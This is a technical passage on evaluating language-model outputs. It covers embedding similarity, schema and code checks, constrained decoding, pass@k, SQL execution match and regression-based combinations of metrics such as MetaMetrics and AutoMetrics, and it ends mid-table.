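Embedding similarity works best when the bad outputs are off topic. In *The Semantic Illusion* (2025), an embedding-based error score averaged 0.49 for artificially created wrong answers and 0.11 for correct ones, with no overlap. On a benchmark of plausible false answers, the averages were 0.33 for false answers and 0.30 for correct ones. When the threshold was low enough to catch these errors, the check also flagged every correct answer, while a small GPT-4o judge flagged 7% of them. Fluent models produce plausible errors like these. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) reports that false answers a language model wrote on request had cosine similarities of 0.86 to 0.96 with true answers, compared with 0.72 to 0.92 for false answers written by people.

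For search, being on topic is most of the task. In *Why Large Language Models can Secretly Outperform Embedding Similarity in Information Retrieval*, Benescu and de Jong (2026) found that model judges did not noticeably outperform embeddings on a standard test of passage relevance. They attribute this partly to the human labels, which also reward surface similarity. When a reasoning judge accepted a passage that the annotators had rejected, the annotators were usually wrong.

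Embedding similarity is also good for finding near-duplicates, provided that wrongly discarding a text does little harm. Bao and colleagues used a cosine threshold of 0.82 to remove puzzle descriptions that revealed the authors' hypotheses, after checking that it caught 95% of known paraphrases. But near-duplicates can contradict each other. When Frias tested a common filter for redundant documents at its default threshold of 0.95, it dropped the contradicting document in 20 to 90% of cases, depending on the encoder.

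Embeddings should also suit short answers when only one answer is correct, because a wrong name has little matching text around it to mask the error. The evidence is mostly indirect. Accuracy falls as texts get longer, and even overlap scores rank systems well on short factual questions. Full sentences are riskier. Frias tested an answer grader at its default threshold of 0.8 and found that it accepted 43 to 85% of wrong answers, although the test deliberately included many that were worded much like the correct ones. For numerical answers, it is better to compare the numbers directly.

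Large differences in quality are easier to detect, particularly after averaging over many outputs. BERTScore ranked translation systems about as well as BLEU did at WMT25. Zaikis and colleagues suggest that plain cosine similarity might also work for comparing translation engines, but they did not test this.

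## What does passing a structural check say about quality?

Failing a structural check, which tests form or behaviour, is usually strong evidence that an output is bad. Passing is weaker evidence that it is good, and becomes weaker still as models improve and nearly every output passes.

### From parsing to passing tests

Suppose a council website needs the bridge notice as JSON, a text format for data, with one field for the site and another for the month when it reopens. A system returns {"site": "Mill Street bridge", "reopens": "July"}. This output parses, includes both fields, and fits a schema that requires text in the first and a month in the second, but the month is wrong. Checks on programs can go further, because a test can run a program and observe what it does.

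| Check | What it rules out | What can still pass | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parses | Missing brackets, stray commentary | Any well-formed data | A parser |
| Fits a schema | Values of the wrong type, such as a number for a month | The wrong month | Someone to write the schema |
| Has the required fields | Omissions | Invented values | A list of required fields |
| Compiles | Syntax errors, missing imports | A program that crashes | A compiler and the right libraries |
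| Runs | Crashes, and endless loops if there is a time limit | Wrong results | A safe environment and sample inputs |
| Passes tests | Wrong results on the tested inputs | Wrong results on other inputs | Someone to work out the right results |

Required fields have their own row because a schema does not always check for them. In JSON Schema, the usual language for such rules, a field is optional unless the schema lists it as required, so an empty object can pass.

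The first few checks in the table take almost no computing time, while those further down take mostly human work. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Code LLM-as-a-Judge via Constrained Perturbation and Calibration*, describe setting up environments and test cases as labour-intensive.

### Reliable rejections, unreliable passes

Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, and people sort them into good and bad:

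| | Bad | Good |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid | 100 | 0 |
| Valid | 270 | 630 |

The check is right every time it rejects an output, which makes it a natural filter to run before a judge. But it catches only 100 of the 370 bad outputs, or 27%. Knowing that an output passed raises the probability that it is good from 63% to just 70%. With validity and quality both coded as 0 or 1, their correlation is

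(100 × 630 − 0 × 270) / √(100 × 900 × 370 × 630) = 0.43

The AUC, with ties counted as half, is 0.27 + 0.73/2 = 0.64. That is about the same as the cosine similarity that Welocalize tried for translations.

Now suppose the developer forces every output to be valid, and 30 of the 100 previously invalid outputs are still bad, the same rate as among the others. The system has improved, since the number of bad outputs has fallen from 370 to 300. But the check now passes every output, including those 300, so its result is constant and has no correlation with quality or anything else.

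### How constrained decoding makes every output valid

A language model writes one token at a time, choosing each from a probability distribution. *JSONSchemaBench* (Geng, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) calls constrained decoding the dominant way to enforce structure. Before each choice, the software works out which tokens could continue a valid output, sets the probability of all others to zero, and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1.

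Suppose a model is filling in a month field and gives "June" a probability of 0.5, "July" 0.2 and "sometime" 0.3. If the schema allows only months, a mask removes "sometime", and the probability of "June" rises to 0.71 and that of "July" to 0.29. Both rise by the same factor, so the mask rules out an unusable answer but doesn't make the right month more likely relative to the wrong one.

In practice, constrained decoding does not always produce valid output. Geng and colleagues collected nearly 10,000 real schemas and tested six constrained-decoding frameworks on them. Without constraints, a small Llama model produced valid output for 65% of the easy schemas from GitHub and 13% of the hard ones, which have 100 to 500 fields. Guidance, the best framework on these two sets, raised the figures to 86% and 41%. Some frameworks reject schemas with features they do not support, and others time out.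 OpenAI's service accepted only 9% of the hard schemas, but its output was valid for all the ones it accepted. These results are from early 2025, and the frameworks may have improved since.

Constraints can make generation faster or slower. Guidance cut the time per token from about 16 milliseconds to 7 on most sets, because it fills in text that the schema dictates without calling the model. Outlines, a framework that first converts the schema into a search pattern, took 3 to 8 seconds to prepare and then 30 to 47 milliseconds per token.

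### Valid data with wrong values

Singh, Khurdula and colleagues (2026), in *The Structured Output Benchmark*, measured validity and accuracy separately for 21 models, including one from their own company. Each model received some text, a question and a JSON schema. The main set has 5,000 questions about Wikipedia passages. In the table, an output is "fully correct" if every value matches the reference exactly. The last two columns can be calculated from the first two, because an invalid output cannot be fully correct.

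| Model | Valid | Fully correct | Share of imperfect outputs that the check catches | Correlation of validity with full correctness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.97% | 48.6% | 0.06% | 0.02 |
| GLM-4.7 | 97.2% | 52.6% | 5.9% | 0.18 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 85.8% | 37.6% | 23% | 0.32 |

The check is nearly as informative for GPT-OSS-20B, the weakest model in the benchmark, as it is in the invented example. It is almost useless for GPT-5.4, even though about half of that model's outputs contain a mistake. Some of these mistakes would not bother a reader. For example, the benchmark counts "United States" as wrong where the reference has "American". About 3% of the references may also contain errors.

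Validity is not much better for comparing models. In the published averages for all 21 models, the correlation between the share of valid outputs and the share of correct values is 0.69. But it falls to −0.12 without GPT-OSS-20B and Ministral-3-14B, which had unusually many invalid outputs. Mathur and colleagues found that outliers had the same effect in translation.

The gap between valid structure and correct values is widest on long texts. When the source was a meeting transcript, Qwen3-30B returned valid JSON 99% of the time but got 20% of the values right. In one case the participants named a target market aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35", which no schema would reject.

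Validity is more informative about quality when something in the software is broken. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, ran one model 5,400 times across six Python set-ups and five business tasks. Only 68% of the outputs were valid. Three set-ups had almost no invalid outputs and average quality scores of 0.91 to 0.94, while the other three had much lower validity and quality. A simple validity check would have identified the set-ups to avoid. But many valid outputs still failed the content tests, especially when the task was to extract data or answer questions about a policy.

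### Does forcing a format harm the content?

Studies disagree about this partly because they compare different things. Asking for JSON in the prompt changes what the model tries to write, while constrained decoding limits which tokens it can choose. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two on mathematics, science and logic problems. In six open-weight models, asking for a format lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing the format lowered it by another 1.6. Letting the model answer freely and then convert its answer in a second step recovered most of the loss. Three newer commercial models lost nothing on average when the prompt asked for a format, but GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on mathematics when the service enforced XML.

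Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, argue that enforcement cannot hurt if everything else stays the same. Let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at step t, which was 0.7 in the month example. If the correct answer satisfies the constraint, its probability changes from P to

P / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Each Z is at most 1, so the probability can only stay the same or rise. In their experiments on open models, constrained decoding matched or beat unconstrained decoding with the same prompt and format. The most consistent gains, of up to 17.4%, came from constraints that contained information about the answer, such as a requirement that it have exactly four letters.

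The proof keeps the reasoning before the answer fixed and assumes one correct string. Real answers can often take several forms, and a constraint might forbid the form the model writes best. The proof also counts a correct answer in the wrong format as an error, so some of the benefit is only better formatting.

Ray (2026), in *The Constraint Tax*, found a case where enforcing a schema made the output much less accurate. A model with 1.5 billion parameters turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. When the prompt only asked for JSON, all the entries were valid and 91.5% were correct. When the software enforced the same schema, all were still valid but only 48% were correct. A validity check would therefore not have distinguished the two versions. Of the 104 faulty entries in the enforced version, 102 were wrong only in the meeting's length, such as 180 minutes instead of 30. One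 possible explanation is that the software's rules were stricter than the schema, a fault that Geng and colleagues found in several frameworks.

Enforcement seems to have little effect on content for larger models, although the evidence is thin. Singh and colleagues turned it on for three commercial models and 115 questions about meetings. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, valid outputs rose from 86.0% to 95.6% and correct values from 23.7% to 27.0%. But the benchmark gives invalid outputs no credit for content. Dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid outputs gives an accuracy of about 28% both before and after, so nearly all of the gain came from fewer invalid outputs. The same calculation gives changes of less than one point for the other two models. GPT-5.4's valid outputs fell from 86.9% to 80.8% with enforcement.

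### Comparing code with a reference

Overlap scores can misjudge programs. Changing "<" to "<=" leaves almost every n-gram intact but can break the program, while renaming every variable changes many n-grams but not the program's behaviour. *CodeBLEU* (2020) tried to fix this by combining four scores: ordinary n-gram overlap, overlap that gives more weight to the programming language's keywords, similarity of the syntax trees, and similarity in how values pass between variables. The evidence for it was that it generally agreed with human scores better than BLEU did, which doesn't show that it agrees with test results.

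In 2021, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI found that programs that behaved differently from the reference often scored higher on BLEU than programs that behaved the same (recounted in *Code Reasoning for Software Engineering Tasks*, 2025). *CodeBERTScore* (2023) reports that BLEU and CodeBLEU correlate with functional correctness at between 0.11 and 0.50, depending on the programming language and the correlation coefficient. The paper's own metric, which compares token embeddings as BERTScore does, correlated better on average. But *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness* (2024) later found that this metric correlated rather weakly with passing tests. *CodeScore* (2023) trained a model to predict test results and did better, with a correlation above 0.6.

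A high score is also weak evidence that a particular program works. *Improving ChatGPT Prompt for Code Generation* (2023) selected the prompt with the best CodeBLEU score, then checked 100 of the programs written from text descriptions and found that only 31 behaved like the reference.

This is still mostly true of newer models. *CONCUR* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 models on writing multithreaded Java programs. GPT-5 scored 0.576 on CodeBLEU and solved 77% of the problems. Zephyr 7B, a small and much older model, scored 0.531 and solved only 3%. Codestral 22B scored lower, at 0.470, but solved 40%. Across all 23 models, however, the published figures give a correlation of 0.72 between CodeBLEU and the share of problems solved, so the score can still separate very good models from very bad ones, as BLEU can in translation. According to *Large Language Models for Multilingual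 Code Intelligence* (2026), researchers have mostly stopped relying on CodeBLEU and now run the programs instead.

### Running the code, and what tests miss

The standard measure is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k generated programs passes all the tests. If a model writes n programs for a problem and c of them pass, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k programs from n. With three passes in ten programs, pass@1 is 0.30 and pass@3 is 1 − 35/120 = 0.71. In the study by Huang and colleagues, allowing three attempts raised GPT-5's result from 77% to 91%. That figure is relevant only if someone can tell which of the three programs works.

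Compiling is a much weaker check than passing tests. Gemini 3 Pro had no compilation errors in that study, yet only 66% of its programs were correct. The rest had other faults, such as two threads waiting for each other forever. Such faults may appear only when the threads run in a particular order, so an ordinary test can pass one day and fail the next. Huang and colleagues therefore used a model checker, a program that systematically works through the possible orders up to a set limit.

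Even this thorough method let some wrong programs through. The researchers read 115 of the 829 programs that had passed and found nine that were wrong, including four that passed the wrong variables around and two whose threads never interacted. They had already added a check on the number of threads, which caught 23 programs. They added it because a program with a single thread avoids most concurrency bugs by not doing the task.

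Ordinary test suites have similar gaps. Suppose a function should return the largest number in a list, and the tests are [3, 1, 2] and [5, 4]. A function that always returns the first number passes both. More tests help, but less so for rare faults. A program that fails on 5% of inputs has a 36% chance of passing 20 random tests and a 0.6% chance of passing 100. If it fails on one input in 10,000, it still has a 99% chance of passing 100. Tests aimed at likely trouble spots, such as an empty list, are more useful than random ones. Gaps matter more if developers train a model on test results, because training rewards any program that passes.

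### Database queries: exact match or execution

Two checks on database queries written in SQL can make opposite mistakes. Suppose the question is which bridges reopen in June, and the reference query selects every bridge whose reopening month equals "June". A query that selects bridges whose reopening month is in a list containing only "June" always returns the same bridges, but an exact text comparison marks it wrong.

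Execution match runs both queries and compares the results, so it accepts the second version. It can also accept a wrong query by chance. If Mill Street is the only closed bridge in the test database, a query for all closed bridges returns the right answer to a question about June. Adding a bridge that is closed until August would expose the mistake. Exact match therefore tends to underestimate a system, while execution on a single small database can overestimate it. Shapiro and colleagues say their SQL task follows the execution-based approach of the Spider and BIRD benchmarks.

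### Can a model judge replace the tests?

A model-based judge can assess a program's correctness without tests, but studies of older models give little reason to trust its verdict. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) had eight models assess 1,405 Java methods and 1,281 Python functions. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, did best but still often misjudged correctness.

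Wang and colleagues tested judges on 1,962 programs of widely varying quality. They started from working programs and had a model introduce faults of a chosen severity, from poor variable names to a wrong algorithm, then ran tests and had people confirm the scores. The judges ranked the programs fairly well but graded them too harshly. They were competent at assessing whether a program worked, but did worse than rule-based metrics such as CodeBLEU on qualities such as readability. The metrics may have done better there partly because many of the programs were edited versions of a reference, so a program's distance from the reference partly measured how much the editing had damaged it.

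### When valid form is the goal

A structural check is a proxy when people care about the content and use the form as a sign of it. But if another program has to read the output, valid form is itself a requirement, because the program can't use an answer it can't parse, however accurate the answer is.

Ray's main experiment, with three models of up to 1.7 billion parameters, shows how much this distinction can matter. When the prompt only asked for JSON, 61.5% of outputs were valid and 19.7% contained the right answer, but only 12.0% were both. One in five of the invalid outputs contained a right answer that a person could have read. Enforcing the schema made all outputs valid but reduced right answers to 11.0%. Accuracy fell by 8.7 percentage points for a person reading the answers, but by only one point for a program that needs valid JSON. Enforcement also raised the share of outputs that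 were valid but wrong from 49.5% to 88.9%.

Benchmarks treat the requirement differently. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *StructEval*, cover 18 formats and, for text formats such as JSON, compute

score = 0.2 × syntax + 0.8 × keywords

where syntax is 1 if the output parses, and keywords is the share of expected elements, mostly named fields, that the output contains. An object that parses but has none of those fields gets 0.2. Once every model's output parses, the syntax term adds 0.2 to every score and no longer separates the models. Singh and colleagues instead set all content scores to zero when an output is invalid. That suits a data pipeline, which cannot use such an output at all, but it would be too harsh for a summary that a person is going to read.

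## Does a learned combination of proxies beat the best single one?

A regression can combine several proxies into one score by fitting their weights to human ratings. The combined score usually matches human ratings slightly better than the best single proxy if the proxies make different mistakes and there are enough ratings. With only a few dozen ratings, it can do worse than the proxies it replaces.

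### How a second proxy adds information

Suppose two proxies correlate with quality at r₁ and r₂, and with each other at r₁₂. The best possible weighted sum of the two then has a correlation R with quality, where

R² = (r₁² + r₂² − 2r₁r₂r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

If both correlate with quality at 0.5, R depends only on how similar they are to each other:

| Correlation between the two proxies | Correlation of the best combination with quality |
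|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 |
| 0.2 | 0.65 |
| 0.5 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.51 |

BLEU and ROUGE count many of the same words, so combining them probably adds little. Combining an overlap score with a check on dates should help more.

Adding more proxies of the same kind hardly helps. If each proxy correlates with quality at 0.5 and with the others at 0.9, combining any number of them can't raise the correlation with quality above 0.53, because no weighting can remove the errors they share. For example, if every proxy gives "until July" the same score as "until June", any combination of them will too.

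The formula can also be written as

R² = r₁² + (r₂ − r₁r₁₂)² / (1 − r₁₂²)

where the second term is what the second proxy adds. It is zero when r₂ = r₁r₁₂. For example, a proxy that correlates with quality at 0.3 adds nothing to one that correlates at 0.5 if the two correlate at 0.6.

A proxy that has no correlation with quality can still be useful in a combination. For example, the earlier judge's score is quality plus length, and a word count can serve as the second proxy. With r₁ = 0.71, r₂ = 0 and r₁₂ = 0.71, the formula gives R = 1, because the regression gives the word count a negative weight, which subtracts length from the judge's score and leaves only quality.

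### MetaMetrics: searching for weights, or growing trees

*MetaMetrics* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2024) combines existing metrics in two ways. Both first rescale every metric to run from 0 (bad) to 1 (good).

One version takes a weighted sum of the proxies and searches for the weights that give the highest Kendall correlation with human ratings. Kendall's τ counts pairs, so it changes in jumps and ordinary regression cannot maximise it directly. The method therefore uses Bayesian optimisation. It tries five sets of weights and fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts the correlation for untried weights and estimates how uncertain each prediction is. It then tries a set of weights whose predicted correlation is high or very uncertain, and updates the model with the result. On most tasks it repeats this step 100 times.

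The other version uses boosted trees, trained with the XGBoost package. These are hundreds of small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Trees can learn rules that a weighted sum cannot express, such as giving high overlap less weight when a summary is very long. A pruned variant repeatedly drops the least useful metric and keeps the set that did best in cross-validation.

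These results are on data the researchers did not use for tuning. All are Kendall correlations except the translation results, which average several measures of agreement.

| Task | Examples for tuning | Best single metric | Plain average | Weighted sum | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, without judges | 510 | 0.140 | 0.151 | 0.174 | 0.210 |
| Summaries, with a GPT-4 judge | 510 | 0.422 | not reported | 0.433 | 0.424 |
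| Answers to questions | 7,675 | 0.494 | 0.449 | 0.512 | 0.536 |
| Image captions, Flickr8k | 1,746 | 0.603 | not reported | 0.664 | 0.670 |
| Image captions, THumB | 600 | 0.292 | not reported | 0.329 | 0.277 |
| Translations, WMT23 | 150,343 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.819 | 0.825 |

For summaries, boosted trees that combined the cheap proxies scored about 50% higher than the best single proxy, but only half as high as the GPT-4 judge alone. Adding the cheap proxies to the judge hardly improved it. The best result for summaries, 0.447, came from trees that used only the judge and UniEval, a trained metric built on a much smaller language model. Adding all the other metrics lowered the result to 0.424.

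For translation, learning the weights did not help. In Winata and colleagues' results, a simple weighted average scored 0.827, ahead of both learned versions, although they write that their method beats all baselines, including simple ensembles. XCOMET-Ensemble, a ready-made combination of trained metrics, matched the boosted trees at 0.825. One likely reason is that most translation metrics are trained on the same WMT ratings, so they share many errors. The weight search kept only three metrics, all of them trained.

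A combination also takes as much time and money to run as all of its parts together. Running the metrics that don't use a judge one after another took 31 minutes for the 1,190 test summaries, compared with under two seconds for BLEU alone. The GPT-4 judge took about two hours on the same summaries and cost about $82 for the whole dataset.

### AutoMetrics: writing new criteria for a new task

MetaMetrics can only combine metrics that already exist, and nobody has designed a metric for, say, travel plans. Ryan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMetrics*, have a language model write new ones. Their method has four steps:

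1. The language model reads outputs that people rated high and low, and proposes criteria that might explain the difference. For product descriptions, one was the strength of the call to action. Ten criteria become simple judge prompts, and five more get a rubric that describes each score from 1 to 5. Two further judges use human-rated examples and an automatically optimised prompt.
2. A search engine and a language model compare the task with the documentation of these 17 judges and of 48 existing metrics, which range from BLEU to large reward models (models trained to predict which answers people prefer). They keep the 30 most relevant.
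3. The method runs all 30 on the human-rated outputs, fits a regression, keeps the five metrics with the largest weights, and fits the regression again.
4. It removes any generated criterion with a negative weight, because more of a good quality should not lower the score. Existing metrics may keep a negative weight, as length might when the goal is conciseness. In one application, to an airline's service agent, this step removed two of the five.

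The regression is partial least squares (PLS). If X holds the standardised metric scores and y the human ratings, PLS looks for the weights w, with a total squared size of 1, that maximise

cov(Xw, y)²

PLS weights each metric in proportion to its own correlation with the ratings, then scales the weighted sum to match the ratings. Unlike ordinary regression, this works even with more metrics than ratings. But it ignores how similar the metrics are, so five near-copies of one metric count five times. It also cannot make the correction for length described earlier, because it gives zero weight to a word count that is uncorrelated with quality.

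### What AutoMetrics achieved

Ryan and colleagues tested the method on five tasks, with GPT-4o-mini and then Qwen3-32B writing the criteria and acting as judge. Both models are now well behind the best available. The table shows Kendall correlations with human feedback, averaged over five runs:

| Method | Simplified sentences | Chatbot answers | Product descriptions | Code suggestions | Travel plans |
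|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best existing metric | 0.246 | 0.327 | 0.193 | 0.138 | 0.074 |
| Boosted trees on MetaMetrics' features | 0.127 | 0.204 | −0.214 | 0.025 | −0.119 |
| Small model fine-tuned on the ratings | 0.076 | 0.039 | 0.054 | 0.049 | 0.223 |
| GPT-4o-mini: plain judge | 0.272 | 0.259 | 0.161 | 0.069 | 0.199 |
| GPT-4o-mini: DnA-Eval | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.174 | 0.152 | 0.185 |
| GPT-4o-mini: AutoMetrics | 0.321 | 0.324 | 0.334 | 0.160 | −0.034 |
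| Qwen3-32B: plain judge | 0.294 | 0.334 | 0.272 | 0.025 | 0.276 |
| Qwen3-32B: DnA-Eval | 0.042 | 0.260 | 0.232 | 0.071 | 0.353 |
| Qwen3-32B: AutoMetrics | 0.316 | 0.342 | 0.382 | 0.145 | 0.365 |

DnA-Eval has the language model choose three criteria and their weights itself, without any human ratings.

With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics came first on every task, but on three of the five its lead over the next-best method was only about 0.01. Its lead was clearest on product descriptions, where it scored 0.38, compared with 0.27 for the plain judge and −0.21 for the combination of MetaMetrics' features. With GPT-4o-mini, it did well on four tasks, but on travel plans its scores had almost no relation to the ratings.

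The paper's headline result is a gain of up to 33.4% over a plain judge, on product descriptions. This is hard to reconcile with its table, where the gain on product descriptions is 40% with Qwen3-32B and 107% with GPT-4o-mini.

Part of the gain may come from finer scores. For product descriptions, the plain judge's entire prompt was "Is this response good (1) or bad (0)?", and the prompt for code suggestions was similar. A judge that can only answer 0 or 1 gives many outputs the same score, while a sum of five scores can rank them. With Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics beat the plain judge by the widest margins on these two tasks. A judge that graded descriptions from 0 to 100 would have been a stronger baseline.

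Chance can also strongly affect scores on the smallest test sets. There were only 72 travel plans, and 37 of them were used for training. Even if the other 35 were all in the test set, a useless metric could easily have scored anywhere between about −0.23 and 0.23. The published confidence intervals reflect differences between runs and don't account for this uncertainty. The runs evidently shared one test set, since the best existing metric has an interval of ±0.00.

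### Which ingredients do the work?

In the 25 runs with Qwen3-32B, AutoMetrics made 125 selections for its final combinations. Of these, 103 were generated judges, 20 were reward models, and two were ParaScoreFree, an embedding-based score for paraphrases. It selected no overlap scores, even for simplified sentences, where references were available.

AutoMetrics replaces human ratings, but a typical combination requires several judge calls for each output, compared with one for a plain judge. The smaller reward model has 3 billion parameters and scores a text in about 0.06 seconds, while the larger one has 70 billion parameters and needs about 130 GB of graphics memory.

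Ryan and colleagues also ran the method with each kind of ingredient alone. These results are for Qwen3-32B on the development sets, so they differ somewhat from those above:

| Ingredients | Simplified sentences | Chatbot answers | Product descriptions | Code suggestions | Travel plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five existing metrics | 0.238 | 0.376 | 0.389 | 0.155 | 0.258 |
| Five generated judges | 0.276 | 0.308 | 0.503 | 0.132 | 0.433 |
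| Best five of both kinds | 0.275 | 0.387 | 0.474 | 0.152 | 0.329 |
| Best one of both kinds | 0.232 | 0.393 | 0.353 | 0.145 | 0.356 |

Existing metrics helped with chatbot answers, the task closest to what the reward models were built for. They worsened results for product descriptions and travel plans, the two tasks with the fewest ratings. The researchers suspect that, with so few ratings, existing metrics matched the ratings by chance and displaced better criteria.

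The last two rows are the most direct test of whether combining metrics helps. Five metrics did better than one on three tasks and worse on the other two. The largest gain, on product descriptions, is also the least certain because the single-metric result varied widely between runs, with an interval of ±0.23. For chatbot answers, adding metrics steadily lowered the correlation, from 0.393 with one to 0.350 with 20.

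In a further experiment, Qwen3-32B wrote short Python programs to score outputs, as an alternative to judge prompts. Across 31 kinds of human rating, the programs had an average correlation of 0.16 with the ratings, compared with 0.28 for judges with a single criterion. The programs beat those judges on some properties that a program can count. In one set of chatbot answers, their correlation was 0.29 for verbosity, compared with 0.19 for the judges, and 0.22 for complexity, compared with 0.15. On helpfulness, the correlation was 0.07 for the programs and 0.33 for the judges.

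### How many ratings are enough?

On the three larger tasks, Ryan and colleagues varied the number of training ratings from 5 to 640, or to 160 for simplified sentences. The correlation levelled off at about 80 ratings, and with fewer, results varied widely from run to run. With 10 or 20 ratings of code suggestions, generated judges alone did better than the full collection, so the software leaves out existing metrics when it has fewer than 80 ratings. This threshold may not apply to product descriptions and travel plans, which had only 57 and 37 training ratings, too few to include in this test.

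A regression with many proxies and few ratings overfits, which means that it fits accidents in the ratings. Suppose someone uses ordinary regression to fit p proxies that are pure noise to n human ratings. The expected value of R² on those same ratings is

p / (n − 1)

If 30 proxies contain no information, an ordinary least-squares fit to 37 ratings still has an expected R² of 30/36 = 0.83, an apparent correlation of about 0.91. On new outputs the correlation would be around zero. Partial least squares (PLS) is less flexible than ordinary least squares, but choosing the best proxies from a long list also inflates the apparent correlation. The best of 30 useless proxies would correlate with 37 ratings at about 0.34 by chance.

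This probably explains why the combination of MetaMetrics' features scored below zero on product descriptions and travel plans. Boosted trees are very flexible, and MetaMetrics had at least 510 examples for most of the tasks on which it did well. On one of its question-answering datasets, which had 90 examples, ROUGE alone scored 0.521 and beat every version of the combination.

Small samples also make the weights unreliable, especially when proxies are similar. In ordinary regression with two standardised proxies, the weight of the second is

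(r₂ − r₁r₁₂) / (1 − r₁₂²)

Suppose two proxies correlate with quality at r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 0.4, and with each other at r₁₂ = 0.9. Their weights are then 0.74 and −0.26, so a higher score on the second proxy lowers the combined score, even though that proxy rises with quality. If r₂ were 0.5, the second weight would be +0.26. With 80 ratings, the standard error of each weight is about 0.22. The 95% interval around −0.26 therefore runs from about −0.7 to 0.2, which is too wide to determine even the sign of the weight.

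PLS would weight the same two proxies in the ratio 5 to 4, which avoids the change of sign, but the combination would correlate with quality at 0.47, worse than the first proxy alone. Ordinary regression would reach 0.51 with unlimited data.

The weights that AutoMetrics publishes call for similar caution. Its two combinations for product descriptions share only one of their five components by name, the judge that uses human-rated examples. One combination gives most weight to avoiding prohibited content, the other to correct formatting. The two may measure overlapping things under different names, but anyone using the components to infer what customers value would get a different list from each combination.

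Its combination for simplified sentences gives nearly equal weights, from 1.63 to 1.71, to four generated criteria, such as conciseness and suitability for the audience. The fifth component, ParaScoreFree, has a weight of −1.61. The negative weight is strange because ParaScoreFree is higher when a sentence keeps its meaning but changes its words, and a good simplification does both. Raters may have disliked heavy rewriting, but an accident seems at least as likely, since ParaScoreFree appeared in so few runs. The filter for negative weights removes only generated criteria, so it did not catch ParaScoreFree. Ryan and colleagues recommend that someone who knows the subject check the list.

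### Three features or 23?

The WMT25 competition produced a test with far more ratings. Hrabal, Glembek and colleagues (2025), in *CUNI and Phrase at WMT25 MT Evaluation Task*, combined the systems of Charles University in Prague and the translation company Phrase. They had 23 scores for each translation: 14 from small trained metrics, one from a fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini that marks errors, and eight from a judge built on the open model Gemma 3. They fitted six kinds of regression to about 150,000 rated translations. A reduced version used just three features, one of each type. These are Kendall correlations with human ratings on two development sets:

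| Method | Google MQM data | WMT22 data |
|---|---|---|
| Best single score | 0.279 | 0.324 |
| Three features, boosted trees | 0.294 | 0.356 |
| 23 features, boosted trees | 0.293 | 0.346 |
| 23 features, linear regression | 0.284 | 0.318 |

The combinations beat the best single score by 0.015 to 0.03, but linear regression on all 23 features fell below it on the WMT22 data. Three well-chosen features did as well as all 23. Most of the 23 are variants of one another, so the extra ones add little.

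These gains are probably slightly overstated. The teams chose boosted trees because they did well on these same two sets, and the official competition used accuracy with ties, which the teams had not tuned for. The results also differ widely between language pairs, which the average doesn't show. For English to German, the 23-feature version raised the correlation from 0.29 for the GPT-4o-mini system to 0.36. For Japanese to Chinese, the correlation fell from 0.25 to 0.16 with the 23-feature version and to 0.20 with the three-feature version.

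Hrabal and colleagues also tried regression on a smaller problem. One of their judges separately grades seven aspects of a translation, such as accuracy and terminology, and another model call combines the seven grades into an overall score. Replacing that call with a regression did not consistently improve the results, though they say an undiscovered programming error may be the reason.

### New data, new judges

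A learned combination can stop working when the outputs change. Winata and colleagues tuned MetaMetrics on one set of image captions and tested it on another:

| Method | Tested on Flickr8k | Tested on THumB |
|---|---|---|
| Best single metric | 0.603 | 0.292 |
| Weighted sum, tuned on the same set | 0.664 | 0.329 |
| Weighted sum, tuned on the other set | 0.638 | 0.298 |
| Boosted trees, tuned on the same set | 0.670 | 0.277 |
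| Boosted trees, tuned on the other set | 0.595 | 0.323 |

The weighted sum lost 0.03 on each set but stayed ahead of the best single metric. The trees lost more on Flickr8k and fell slightly behind the best single metric there. On THumB, the trees did better when tuned on Flickr8k than when tuned on THumB itself, perhaps because Flickr8k had almost three times as many examples.

MetaMetrics also transferred reasonably well to new languages. On two WMT24 language pairs absent from its tuning data, it averaged 0.731, about the same as the best single metric (0.730). In both of these tests the task stayed the same. Moving from captions to travel plans would be a much bigger change. MetaMetrics' features did poorly in the AutoMetrics study, which suggests that even refitting the weights may not be enough if none of the features suits the new task.

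The individual metrics in a combination can also fail to transfer. Phrase fine-tuned one of its small metrics only on scores derived from marked errors. It was the best of the company's small metrics on the Google data, with a correlation of 0.262, but its correlation on the WMT22 data was 0.006. A version also trained on human-corrected translations reached 0.257 on the Google data and 0.308 on the WMT22 data. A regression fitted only to the Google data could not have accounted for the first version's failure on WMT22.

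Replacing the judge model causes a similar problem. Ryan and colleagues found that criteria produced with one language model matched human ratings less closely when another model applied them. They advise rerunning the whole method when a better model comes out. Users therefore need to keep their human ratings and collect new ones if the outputs have also changed.

### Fitting the weights to a judge

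A judge can label thousands of outputs in an hour, so fitting the regression to its labels instead of human ratings solves the label shortage. However, the regression then learns from the judge's biased labels as well as its accurate ones.

Suppose the judge is again the one that scores quality plus length. One available proxy is quality plus an equal amount of random noise, and another is a word count. The proxy alone correlates with the judge at 0.50 and with people, who care only about quality, at 0.71. A regression fitted to the judge gives the proxy a weight of 0.5 and the word count a weight of 1:

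| Score | Correlation with the judge | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| Noisy quality proxy alone | 0.50 | 0.71 |
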